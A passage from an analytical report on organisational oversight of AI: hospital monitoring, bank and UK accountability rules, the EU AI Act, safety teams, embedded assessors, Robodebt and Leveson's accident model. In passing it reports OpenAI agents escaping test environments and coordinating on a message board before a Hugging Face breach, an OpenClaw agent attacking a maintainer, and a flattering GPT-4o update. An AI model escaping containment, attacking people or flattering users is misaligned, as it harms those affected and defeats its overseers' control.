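Many of the arrangements that radiologists described to Chow and colleagues depend on staff reporting errors. Some hospitals have a folder for questionable scans or a form that staff open with a QR code, and local AI leads have paid time to review the cases and send them to the vendor. These arrangements are cheap, but busy staff often do not report, and those who do tend to report errors and not the cases the system got right, so the hospital cannot calculate an error rate.

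A more common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' written reports afterwards. Chow and colleagues give no figures for the workload, but a rough calculation shows why hospitals find this hard to sustain. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 200 scans a month, checking one AI tool takes about 17 hours a month, and checking ten takes about as much time as one full-time employee works. One radiologist in the United States used software to read the reports and list only the disagreements. If the AI and the radiologist disagreed on a tenth of scans, this would cut the work to under two hours a month per tool. But the software would miss any error that the radiologist had copied from the AI, because the two would then agree.

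Other hospitals compare predictions directly with outcomes. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how a team at UC Davis Health in California compared a model's predictions of emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays with actual events over the following year, for patients of different races, genders and neighbourhoods. The four health systems in the Epic study kept calculating the old version's scores in the background after switching to the new one, so researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

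It is unclear how much routine monitoring achieves. The 2021 sepsis test shows that a careful study can find a serious weakness, but a hospital's monthly check has fewer cases and less expert time. The team that retrained its models told Owens and colleagues that its predictions always drift, which suggests that its dashboard detects change. Neither Owens and colleagues nor Chow and colleagues measured how many faults routine monitoring catches or whether it helps patients.

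Pooling data could help small hospitals in particular. The American College of Radiology has launched a registry, Assess-AI, to track how imaging AI performs across the United States. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would need four years to collect the 480 cases alone, but twenty such hospitals could collect them together in under three months. A pooled average would hide a fault that affected only one hospital, such as a problem with a new scanner, so each hospital would still need some of its own checks.

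### Monitoring outside hospitals

The reasons nobody monitors these systems are likely to apply in other sectors, because any company can reward launches, leave maintenance out of the budget and assume that the vendor is checking. The hospital percentages cannot be applied to other sectors, and other companies may find it harder in some ways to notice errors. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis. The invented insurer learns that it wrongly rejected a claim only if the customer complains, and a customer who gives up looks the same in its records as one who had no valid claim. It also has no medical researchers who might notice strange data while working on something else.

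The insurer's task is easier in one respect, because it can keep 200 old late claims with known answers and run them through the assistant after every update. If the number of wrong answers rises from 4 to 40, the insurer will know the same day, without waiting a year for enough cases. Hospitals can do something similar, and one radiologist suggested that regional networks build shared sets of scans for this purpose.

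Testing on a fixed set of old cases can detect changes in the model but not changes in the world. If hospitals began issuing discharge letters in a format the assistant could not read, it would still handle the 200 old claims correctly while rejecting new ones. The insurer would therefore also need somebody to decide a fresh sample of claims by hand every month, and this is the check most likely to lapse when the budget is tight.

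## How organisations and laws assign responsibility for oversight

The insurer's monthly check of late claims is less likely to lapse if one person has a duty to do it and another would notice if it stopped. Organisations arrange this in several ways, which differ in who decides how to use an AI system, who checks it and who can stop it.

| Scheme | Who decides | Who checks | Who can stop the system | Main weakness |
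|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system owner | The owner | The owner's own staff | The owner | Nobody independent checks the owner |
| Committee | The members together | Whoever the committee asks | The committee, when it meets | Decisions are slow, and members can leave the work to one another |
| Three lines of defence | The operating team | A risk department, with internal auditors checking both | The operating team, and the risk department if it has that power | It is expensive, and the checkers may know little about daily work |
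| Personally liable senior manager | The manager, or people the manager appoints | The manager's staff, and sometimes a regulator | The manager | The manager may hear of a fault late, or concentrate on self-protection |
| Separate safety team | Product managers or top executives | The safety team | Top executives, or the team if it has a veto | Executives can overrule the team or close it |

Many organisations combine these schemes. For example, most US hospitals with predictive AI named more than one accountable group. A committee brings departments together, but if it meets once a month, staff wait about two weeks on average to bring it a problem. Oversight works better if the committee sets the rules and one person can stop the system between meetings.

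### Three lines of defence in banks

The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the three lines of defence in a 2013 paper. Operating teams form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance departments form the second and challenge those teams. Internal auditors form the third and tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

US banks have long divided the oversight of their models in a similar way. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covers quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The FDIC (2024) text gives the model owner, usually in a business unit, "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". The owner has to report new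 or changed models promptly and make sure somebody has validated them. Control staff set limits, manage independent validation and should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal auditors check that both groups follow the rules, without repeating their tests.

Two other parts of the 2011 guidance would help with the insurer's failures of knowledge. The guidance says that banks should study the cases in which staff overrode a model, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. Banks should also check a vendor's model against their own results, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

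On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter and looser text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Describes a model owner with ultimate accountability | Recommends identifying who is responsible for each key activity |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | People who challenge a model need enough standing to bring about changes |
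| List of models | A specific party should keep one for the whole bank | Describes such a list as common industry practice |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Does not mention them | Excludes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI agents.

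The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and applies the framework mainly to generative AI and agents. It ranks systems by the harm they could do, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's leaders may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and keep a complete list of systems. The framework also describes an overseer who actively monitors a system with both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, which the insurer's overseer did not have.

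The word "may" matters because the framework sets no requirements for banks. In another bulletin, on an August 2026 rule, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to prioritise material financial risks over concerns about process and documentation. An examiner who finds an AI agent without an owner can raise the matter, but will probably struggle to insist on a correction unless the gap threatens the bank's finances.

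### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

British law makes individual executives answer to a regulator. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking found that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, the same excuses that Thompson examined. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, taking effect for banks in March 2016, for insurers in December 2018 and for most other financial firms a year later.

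Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can penalise a manager if it can show three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

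The third condition protects a manager who took sensible precautions but was unlucky. It also makes ignorance a weak defence, because asking the right questions can be one of the reasonable steps.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime can assign responsibility for AI without a special post. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority pointed to existing posts, such as the heads of operations and risk. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime while keeping senior managers' personal duty.

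A case from before the AI boom shows how the regime applies to technology. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the risks of its main supplier, such as getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The insurer's executives could be asked whether they took similar steps with their vendor.

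### The insurer under two of these schemes

Suppose the insurer's assistant normally rejects 10 late claims a month, all correctly. After the vendor's update it rejects 30, 20 of them wrongly. The insurer rejects about 6,000 claims a month in total, so the head of claims would not notice 20 more in the weekly figures.

| When | Three lines of defence | Personally liable senior manager |
|---|---|---|
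| Before the update | The head of claims, as owner, arranges to receive the vendor's notices | The chief operating officer may ask who receives them |
| Day of the update | The risk department runs old late claims through the new version and finds the fault | Nothing happens unless the chief operating officer has ordered a test |
| End of the first month | The risk department sees 30 rejected late claims instead of ten | The monthly report contains whatever figures the chief operating officer asked for |
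| Months later | Auditors find any test that the risk department has skipped | Customers complain, and the regulator asks what the chief operating officer did to prevent the fault |

With three lines of defence, a test on the day of the update would protect almost all the customers. If the vendor's notice still went to the wrong mailbox, the monthly comparison would reveal the fault after about 20 wrong rejections. If the risk department looked only at totals, it would miss the fault, and auditors arriving after six months would find that nobody had run the test and that perhaps 120 customers were unpaid.

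The insurer already had something like the first two lines, because claims staff used the assistant and the risk department approved it. But the risk department's duty ended at launch. Adding auditors would not fix this unless somebody also extended that duty to later versions, as the bank guidance does.

Personal liability helps detect problems indirectly, by giving the chief operating officer a reason to pay for the tests before anything goes wrong. If there is a failure, her answers to the regulator may help explain it. But if she is worried mainly about her own position, she may collect signed assurances from each department without checking whether they are true.

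The Prudential Regulation Authority combines the two schemes for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Since May 2024 it has expected each of these banks, under its principles, to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on deployers of high-risk AI, such as systems used for recruitment, credit scoring or policing. *Article 26* of the official text requires them to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This addresses two of the problems faced by the overseer at the insurer, her lack of knowledge and her lack of authority. It doesn't mention time, though a court might treat enough time as part of the necessary support.

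The deployer's other duties under Article 26 include these:

- monitor the system, following the provider's instructions;
- stop using it, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- immediately report a serious incident, to the provider first;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

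The organisation has the duty to suspend a dangerous system, and Article 26 leaves it free to arrange its own staff. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can interrupt them, for instance with a stop button. A company could therefore install the button and still require a director's permission to press it. Courts may have to decide whether an overseer in that position has the "necessary" authority.

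These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that some other high-risk systems have until 2028. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment did not change Article 26 itself.

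The invented insurer would probably still fall outside Article 26 in 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that handles claims for private insurers. An insurer that uses AI to price health policies will have to assess the AI's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and describe its arrangements for human oversight, internal governance and complaints. Financial firms that follow the EU's financial rules on internal governance will automatically meet Article 26's duty to monitor, so how well they monitor AI will depend largely on how well those rules deal with it.

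A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider must then generally cooperate and disclose known limitations and failure modes. These warnings have to pass from one company to the other, and the insurer's vendor failed at that step because its notice did not reach the right person.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

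The companies that build the most powerful models have a separate set of rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security contains a commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The commitment has four parts:

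| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Executives and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | An internal auditor or outside assessors |

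This arrangement is close to three lines of defence with a board committee above them. The executive in charge of support and monitoring should not also run research or product development, because they would then be checking their own work. Companies must also provide enough staff, money and computing power for the job, and let employees raise concerns without retaliation.

The underlying legal duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code would have required OpenAI, which signed it, to decide who was responsible for handling an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it could not ensure that this person heard about the message board in May.

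### OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays the report and OpenAI's reply of 18 August, in which a spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. As The Next Web notes, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on separate risks, so the disagreement is mainly over whether a team still exists.

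Spreading oversight across teams has advantages. The people who build a model know more about it than a central group that reads their reports, and they can change it sooner. TNW also points out that warnings sent to a central team can be filed without anyone acting on them. Widder and Nafus found a related problem among engineers, who readily left it to others in the supply chain to deal with harm. A central safety team could encourage the same habit.

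A dedicated team can consider several risks together and has no product to launch. A specialist inside a product team, by contrast, may have to tell a manager who may also decide their bonus that the product must wait. A dedicated team also gives everyone a known place to take a warning, which could have helped the groups at OpenAI that came across the agents' message board.

The Hugging Face breach does not settle the argument. The Preparedness team still existed when agents escaped their test environments between May and July, so a dedicated team was not enough to prevent the breach. But there is no record that the team knew about the message board and failed to act.

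TNW also reports that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August, after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the company's "critical" threshold. On 18 August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a pause in training as well. Somebody at OpenAI could therefore slow or stop work after the reorganisation, but TNW noted that the company had not said who decided to slow work on the next model.

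It therefore makes sense to spread the analysis but leave the final decision to one executive. Specialists can work beside the engineers and report their findings to an executive who has no product to launch and can stop a release. The structure OpenAI describes could work this way if Jain can stop a release and the specialists can go to her without their product managers' approval.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

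Outsiders can also do some of the checking. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the non-profit that also examined the Hugging Face breach, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic likened them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

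An embedded assessor can ask to see what a published report leaves out. Outside assessors at OpenAI in June might have asked several teams why agents were using a message board. They also have no stake in a product's success. But if their scope is limited, each assessor may see only one part of the company, as separate departments do. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach had a similar weakness because it covered only one week.

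The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' independence and power. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and they work for an authority that can issue orders and fines. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, so David Krueger's earlier concern that such groups depend on companies for access applies here. Publishing reports gives the assessors some influence, but they can only persuade others to stop a system. The arrangements are also too recent to show whether assessors find faults that employees miss.

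### When nobody could be accountable

All these schemes assume that an organisation can find somebody suitable to answer for a system. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make this impossible, a condition they call constitutive AI unaccountability. They compare being accountable to being a company director, because both statuses exist only when institutions create them and give them to people who can perform the role. If nobody can perform the role, effort won't make anyone accountable unless the arrangement changes.

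The researchers chose their 15 papers by starting with a database search for work on AI or algorithms containing words such as "unaccountable", which returned 472 results. Their 27 interviews, with 13 technical experts, seven lawyers and seven people who study technology in society, came from an earlier project. They derived 20 conditions in nine categories from this material and turned each condition into a diagnostic question. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, an incident report and a security analysis, they found 17 of the 20 conditions.

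The table applies five of the conditions to the insurer.

| Condition | At the insurer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion within the organisation | Four departments each have part of the job | Naming an owner |
| Diffusion between organisations | The vendor changes the model, and neither company has to test the result | A new contract |
| Erosion over time | The risk department's approval refers to an old version | A test after every update |
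| Nominal responsibility | The overseer signs rejections but cannot stop the assistant | Giving her the power to pause it |
| No legal personhood | Nobody can sue the assistant | Nothing under present law, but customers can sue the insurer |

The insurer has all five conditions, but its management could deal with the first four in a few weeks, and the fifth does not prevent anyone from holding the company to account. So finding these conditions is poor evidence that accountability is impossible. Another of the 20 conditions is that practitioners have never heard of the relevant standards, which a training course could change.

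Nguyen and colleagues could reply that all these remedies change the arrangement, which they never ruled out. They write that whether an arrangement must change, and how deeply, varies. But this reply makes their central claim much less surprising, because if an arrangement includes its defects by definition, no effort that leaves the arrangement unchanged can remove them. Their disagreement with Cooper and colleagues, who think better practice can weaken the barriers, is then partly about whether to call a remedy an effort or a change of arrangement.

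The score of 17 out of 20 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw because an incident had made it a compelling case, and they did not test a system that people agree is well governed. A hospital with a careful monitoring programme might still meet ten or twelve of the conditions, since every AI system lacks legal personhood and most have several suppliers. Searching for papers about unaccountability tends to find writers who already believe in it. One researcher coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the results. The framework may still include the right conditions, but nobody knows how many of them, or which ones, leave a victim without an answer.

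The argument is strongest where no accountable person is available. For more than a week after the OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer, nobody could identify its operator. Telling the agent's developers to try harder would not have produced a name, but a rule requiring every agent to carry its operator's identity might have. The questions are useful here because they direct attention to the missing person or power before anyone writes another policy. Applying the condition of nominal responsibility, for example, would identify the insurer's overseer as a potential moral crumple zone, although that condition rests on only six of the 563 coded passages.

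### How many organisations have named owners

Surveys suggest that formal oversight of AI is still patchy. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, collects figures from three of them. BSI sells training and certification in AI management, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies need more of both. The AI Company Data Initiative, a Thomson Reuters Foundation project, compiled data on 3,000 companies. Foundry, a technology publisher, surveyed 662 IT leaders and 249 business users, and BSI's own 2025 survey covered more than 850 business leaders in eight countries.

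| What organisations have | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | AI Company Data Initiative |
| Assessments of AI's impact | 28% | AI Company Data Initiative |
| A policy on human oversight of AI systems | 12% | AI Company Data Initiative |
| An AI steering committee or task force, or plans for one | 83% | Foundry |
| A formal process for approving AI | 53% | Foundry |
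| A formal assessment of how AI systems perform | 35% | BSI |
| An AI governance programme | 24% | BSI |

The surveys used different samples and questions, so the differences between their figures may mean little. Foundry's 83 per cent also includes organisations that only intend to set up a committee. Within the first survey, however, board oversight was more than three times as common as a policy on human oversight, so a board may receive reports about AI from a company that has never decided who should watch each system.

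BSI also reports that 63 per cent of organisations more than ten years old had a person or team in charge of AI compliance, compared with 41 per cent of those under five years old. BSI credits these figures to Foundry but presents them beside figures on governance programmes that resemble those from its own survey, so it is unclear which sample they come from. Having a company-wide compliance team does not mean that each AI system has an owner. A company needs a register of its AI systems to know whether every system has an owner, but BSI's collection has no figures on how many organisations keep a register or have a procedure for AI incidents.

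### Whether naming an owner reduces harm

Direct evidence is scarce. BSI, despite its interest in the subject, found little evidence that any one governance model consistently outperforms the others or best prevents failures. It still maintains that a named person brings clarity and direction. That is plausible, but clarity and direction do not measure how many people a system harms.

Some indirect evidence favours naming someone as responsible for oversight. Partners in Cymek's 2018 experiment checked more when they expected individual feedback, and WhatsApp's dedicated team adopted more of an AI's fixes than scattered engineers did. Neither study measured harm to customers, and feedback on a person's work may matter more than a title.

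Other cases show that assigning someone responsibility can achieve little by itself. OpenAI had leaders in charge of responding to incidents in July 2026, but they lacked the facts that would have changed their decision. Most hospitals could name who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, while the staff whom Owens and colleagues interviewed described monitoring as improvised. In *Who should own AI?*, Smith (2026) argues that governance depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights, performance reviews and managers' authority. The argument draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders by Catalyst, a non-profit that works on women's careers. The survey was about how organisations govern inclusive workplace culture, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

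A rough calculation shows why an owner might make a large difference at one company and hardly any at another. Suppose a manager has a 30 per cent chance of hearing about a fault in the insurer's assistant, and better monitoring would raise this to 90 per cent. Suppose also that a manager with no clear duty acts 40 per cent of the time, while an owner with the power to stop the assistant acts 95 per cent of the time.

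| Chance that somebody stops the fault | Poor monitoring | Good monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | 12% | 36% |
| Owner with the power to stop the assistant | 29% | 86% |

In this invented example, naming an owner adds 17 percentage points when monitoring is poor and 50 when it is good. The same pattern holds whenever a fault must first reach someone and that person must then act. Researchers could therefore conclude that owners achieve little if they studied only companies with poor monitoring, or a lot if they studied only well-monitored ones.

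Comparing companies that appoint owners for their AI systems with companies that don't would also mislead, because those that do are probably larger, older and better funded. A company with 50 business units could get a better comparison by choosing 25 at random to appoint owners first. It could then plant the same harmless fault in a test copy of each unit's system, send the results through the usual channels, and record how long each unit took to pause the system. Repeating this with improved monitoring in half the units with owners and half of those without would show how much of the benefit came from the owner and how much from better information.

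## How organisational failure differs from technical misalignment

Naming an owner or improving monitoring changes only how an organisation handles an AI system, while retraining changes only the model. To prevent a repeat of an incident, investigators therefore have to work out whether the fault was in the model or in how the organisation handled it.

| | Technical misalignment | Organisational failure |
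|---|---|---|
| What is at fault | The model pursues something its developers did not intend | People lack the duty, knowledge or authority to prevent harm, or have them and do nothing |
| What evidence would reveal it | The model misbehaves in tests although its instructions are clear and it is able to follow them | Records show that somebody knew of the problem and nobody with authority heard or acted |
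| What would repair it | Retraining or replacing the model | Assigning duties, passing on information, and giving somebody the power to stop the system |

At the invented insurer, an investigator would start with the assistant's instructions. If nobody wrote the exception for late claims into them, the old version of the model was just more lenient, and the fault lies with the insurer. If the exception is there and the new version ignores it, the investigator would test whether the model can apply it to a simple claim. If the model cannot read hospital letters, it lacks an ability rather than being misaligned. If it reads them correctly and still rejects the claims, perhaps because its training rewarded low payouts, it is misaligned. In every case the insurer also failed to test the update, so it would still be responsible even if the model were at fault.

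### Four combinations

A system can fail to do what its developers intended, and the organisation around it can separately fail to notice a problem or to act on it.

| | The organisation noticed and acted | The organisation did not notice or did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The system did what its developers intended** | Australian welfare checks before Robodebt: computers found differences between tax and benefit records, and officers investigated before demanding money | Robodebt: a computer averaged people's income as its designers intended, and the government demanded money that many people did not owe |
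| **The system did not do what its developers intended** | The GPT-4o update of April 2025: the model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days | OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach: they escaped their test environments, and testing continued after early warnings |

The difference between the columns is a matter of degree. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, so even that case involved some organisational failure. Which row a case belongs in depends on whose intentions count. Robodebt's designers intended the computer to average people's income, but the law required something else.

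### What Robodebt calculated

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded repayment from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. The government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview from the commission's report.

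The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. A clerk could have done the central calculation by hand:

1. The government obtained the income that employers had reported to the tax office for each person.
2. A computer compared this with the income the person had declared while receiving benefits.
3. If the figures differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the computer divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period, which was often a whole year.
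5. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the computer recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

Suppose somebody earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly receives benefits for the other half. The employer reports $13,000, which the computer spreads over 26 fortnights at $500 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplification of the real rules), the computer calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person owes nothing, but the computer raises a debt of $2,600, to which the scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty.

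Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they received help when they had little or no income. Averaging income is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Students are unlikely to be among them because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who reported to the Commission. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income.

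Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment and asking employers for details where necessary. From September 2016, the government sent 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to disprove a debt up to five years old, although the government's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing these technical faults would have left the averaging in place. Replacing the computer with staff would not have removed it either, because the manual version that staff ran in 2015, before the online system existed, also relied on averaging when people did not respond. An internal analysis in 2014 had already found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from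 the amounts that staff calculated by hand.

The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

### What the two departments knew

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid the benefits and designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was in charge of policy and legislation, and its staff doubted from the start that averaging was lawful. The table draws on the Commission's overview and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

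| When | Who knew something | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's lawyers thought that averaged debts might conflict with the law | DHS apparently did not receive their advice at the time |
| March 2015 | DHS managers knew that the plan relied on averaging and that DSS thought it needed new legislation | The proposal to Cabinet left out both facts |
| Late 2015 | DHS staff knew that about 60 per cent of people in the pilot had not responded | They drafted a brief for the head of DHS, but a manager's decision kept it from going to her |
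| February 2017 | DSS still held the 2014 advice | DSS at first gave the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, only a newer opinion in favour of averaging |
| 2017 | DHS knew that a tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt | It corrected individual cases and carried on |
| August 2018 | DSS received a draft opinion from an outside law firm that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |

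The first row looks like an ordinary information silo. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Commission found no evidence that DSS's advice reached DHS in November 2014. SBS reported Holmes's remark that DSS had legal advice and had "not given it to DHS".

But this silo lasted only about two months. DSS staff emailed their objections to DHS in January 2015, and in February a document for ministers said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March no longer mentioned averaging and said the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission found that one DHS manager had set out to mislead Cabinet, but it could not conclude the same about two colleagues involved in changing the text.

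Robodebt was therefore only partly a failure to share knowledge. A record open to both departments would have helped in November 2014, but it would have done little to stop officials who understood the objection from leaving it out. Some warnings reached people with authority. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisor and director in 2016 and emailed the head of DHS in January 2017. The Commission found that the head of DHS failed to engage with them.

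Divided knowledge still mattered in 2017, when the head of DSS assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme met legal requirements, unaware that his own department held advice to the contrary. Somebody had probably told him in 2015 that his staff were worried about the plan, so under Thompson's test he had reason to ask. The Ombudsman relied on his letter, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

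The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, most of them about people and procedures rather than software. They include attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, requiring the two agencies to disclose advice to each other, and giving front-line staff a way to comment on new programmes. DSS lawyers would have to finalise a draft opinion within three months or record why they had not. Two recommendations directly address automated decisions, asking the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Holmes warned that the effect of her recommendations would depend on the government of the day, because leaders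 set an organisation's culture.

### Leveson's account of accidents

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who also helped investigate the Therac-25, offers a general theory of how a system can cause harm when each part works as specified. She treats an accident as a failure of control, where a controller may be a person, a department or a computer program. Engineers had traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures, such as a broken valve followed by an operator's mistake.

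A controller needs a goal, the power to affect the system, a picture of how the system works and what state it is in, and information to keep that picture up to date. Leveson calls the picture a process model, a term unrelated to AI models. The insurer's overseer and its head of claims each lack some of these four things.

| What a controller needs | The overseer who signs rejections | The head of claims |
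|---|---|---|
| A goal | Prevent wrong rejections | Prevent wrong rejections |
| Power to affect the system | Can refuse to sign, but cannot stop the assistant | Can stop the assistant |
| An accurate picture | Thinks the summary contains everything important | Thinks the assistant still accepts valid late claims |
| Up-to-date information | Cannot see the hospital letter | Sees only total rejections |

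Accidents happen when a controller's picture of the system is wrong, or when two controllers' pictures conflict. Leveson's clearest example is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component worked as specified, but the specifications did not require the water valve to open before the catalyst valve.

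Two groups often have conflicting understandings of their duties where those duties meet. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer thought she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought the officer was tracking them there too. At a steelworks, a signal showing the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

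People can also share a mistaken belief. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Designers and operators believed that the catalyst could not react with the chemical they used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites. A meeting of everyone at Moerdijk would have reinforced the mistaken belief, much as the insurer's departments could all agree that the assistant had passed its tests.

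The theory fits Robodebt less neatly. Cabinet's picture of the scheme was wrong, but some officials at DHS had an accurate one and kept it from others. The Commission found that DHS was under intense pressure to deliver savings, so Leveson's first condition, the goal, explains these officials' conduct better. More accurate information would not correct a controller pursuing the wrong goal.

Almost any accident can be redescribed afterwards as a lack of control, so the theory's success in explaining past disasters is weak evidence for it. Helping engineers find dangers beforehand would be a better test, but Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, an established method of hazard analysis. For AI, the theory is mainly useful because it leads investigators to examine how each person understood the system and how each program represented it, even when nothing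 has broken.

### Preventing misbehaviour or stopping it

An organisation with a limited safety budget has to choose between making a system less likely to misbehave and getting better at stopping it. Let a be the chance that the system misbehaves in a given year, and d the chance that the organisation stops it in time if it does. Harm occurs only if the system misbehaves and nobody stops it, so the chance of harm is a(1 − d).

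| | Chance of misbehaviour (a) | Chance of stopping it (d) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Better model | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.5% |
| Better organisation | 0.10 | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.25% |

Raising d from 0.50 to 0.75 halves the chance that the organisation misses the problem, from 0.50 to 0.25. This has the same effect as halving a, so the better improvement is whichever is cheaper. The insurer cannot retrain its vendor's model, so it would mostly have to raise d, although it could also lower a by writing clearer instructions or keeping late claims away from the assistant.

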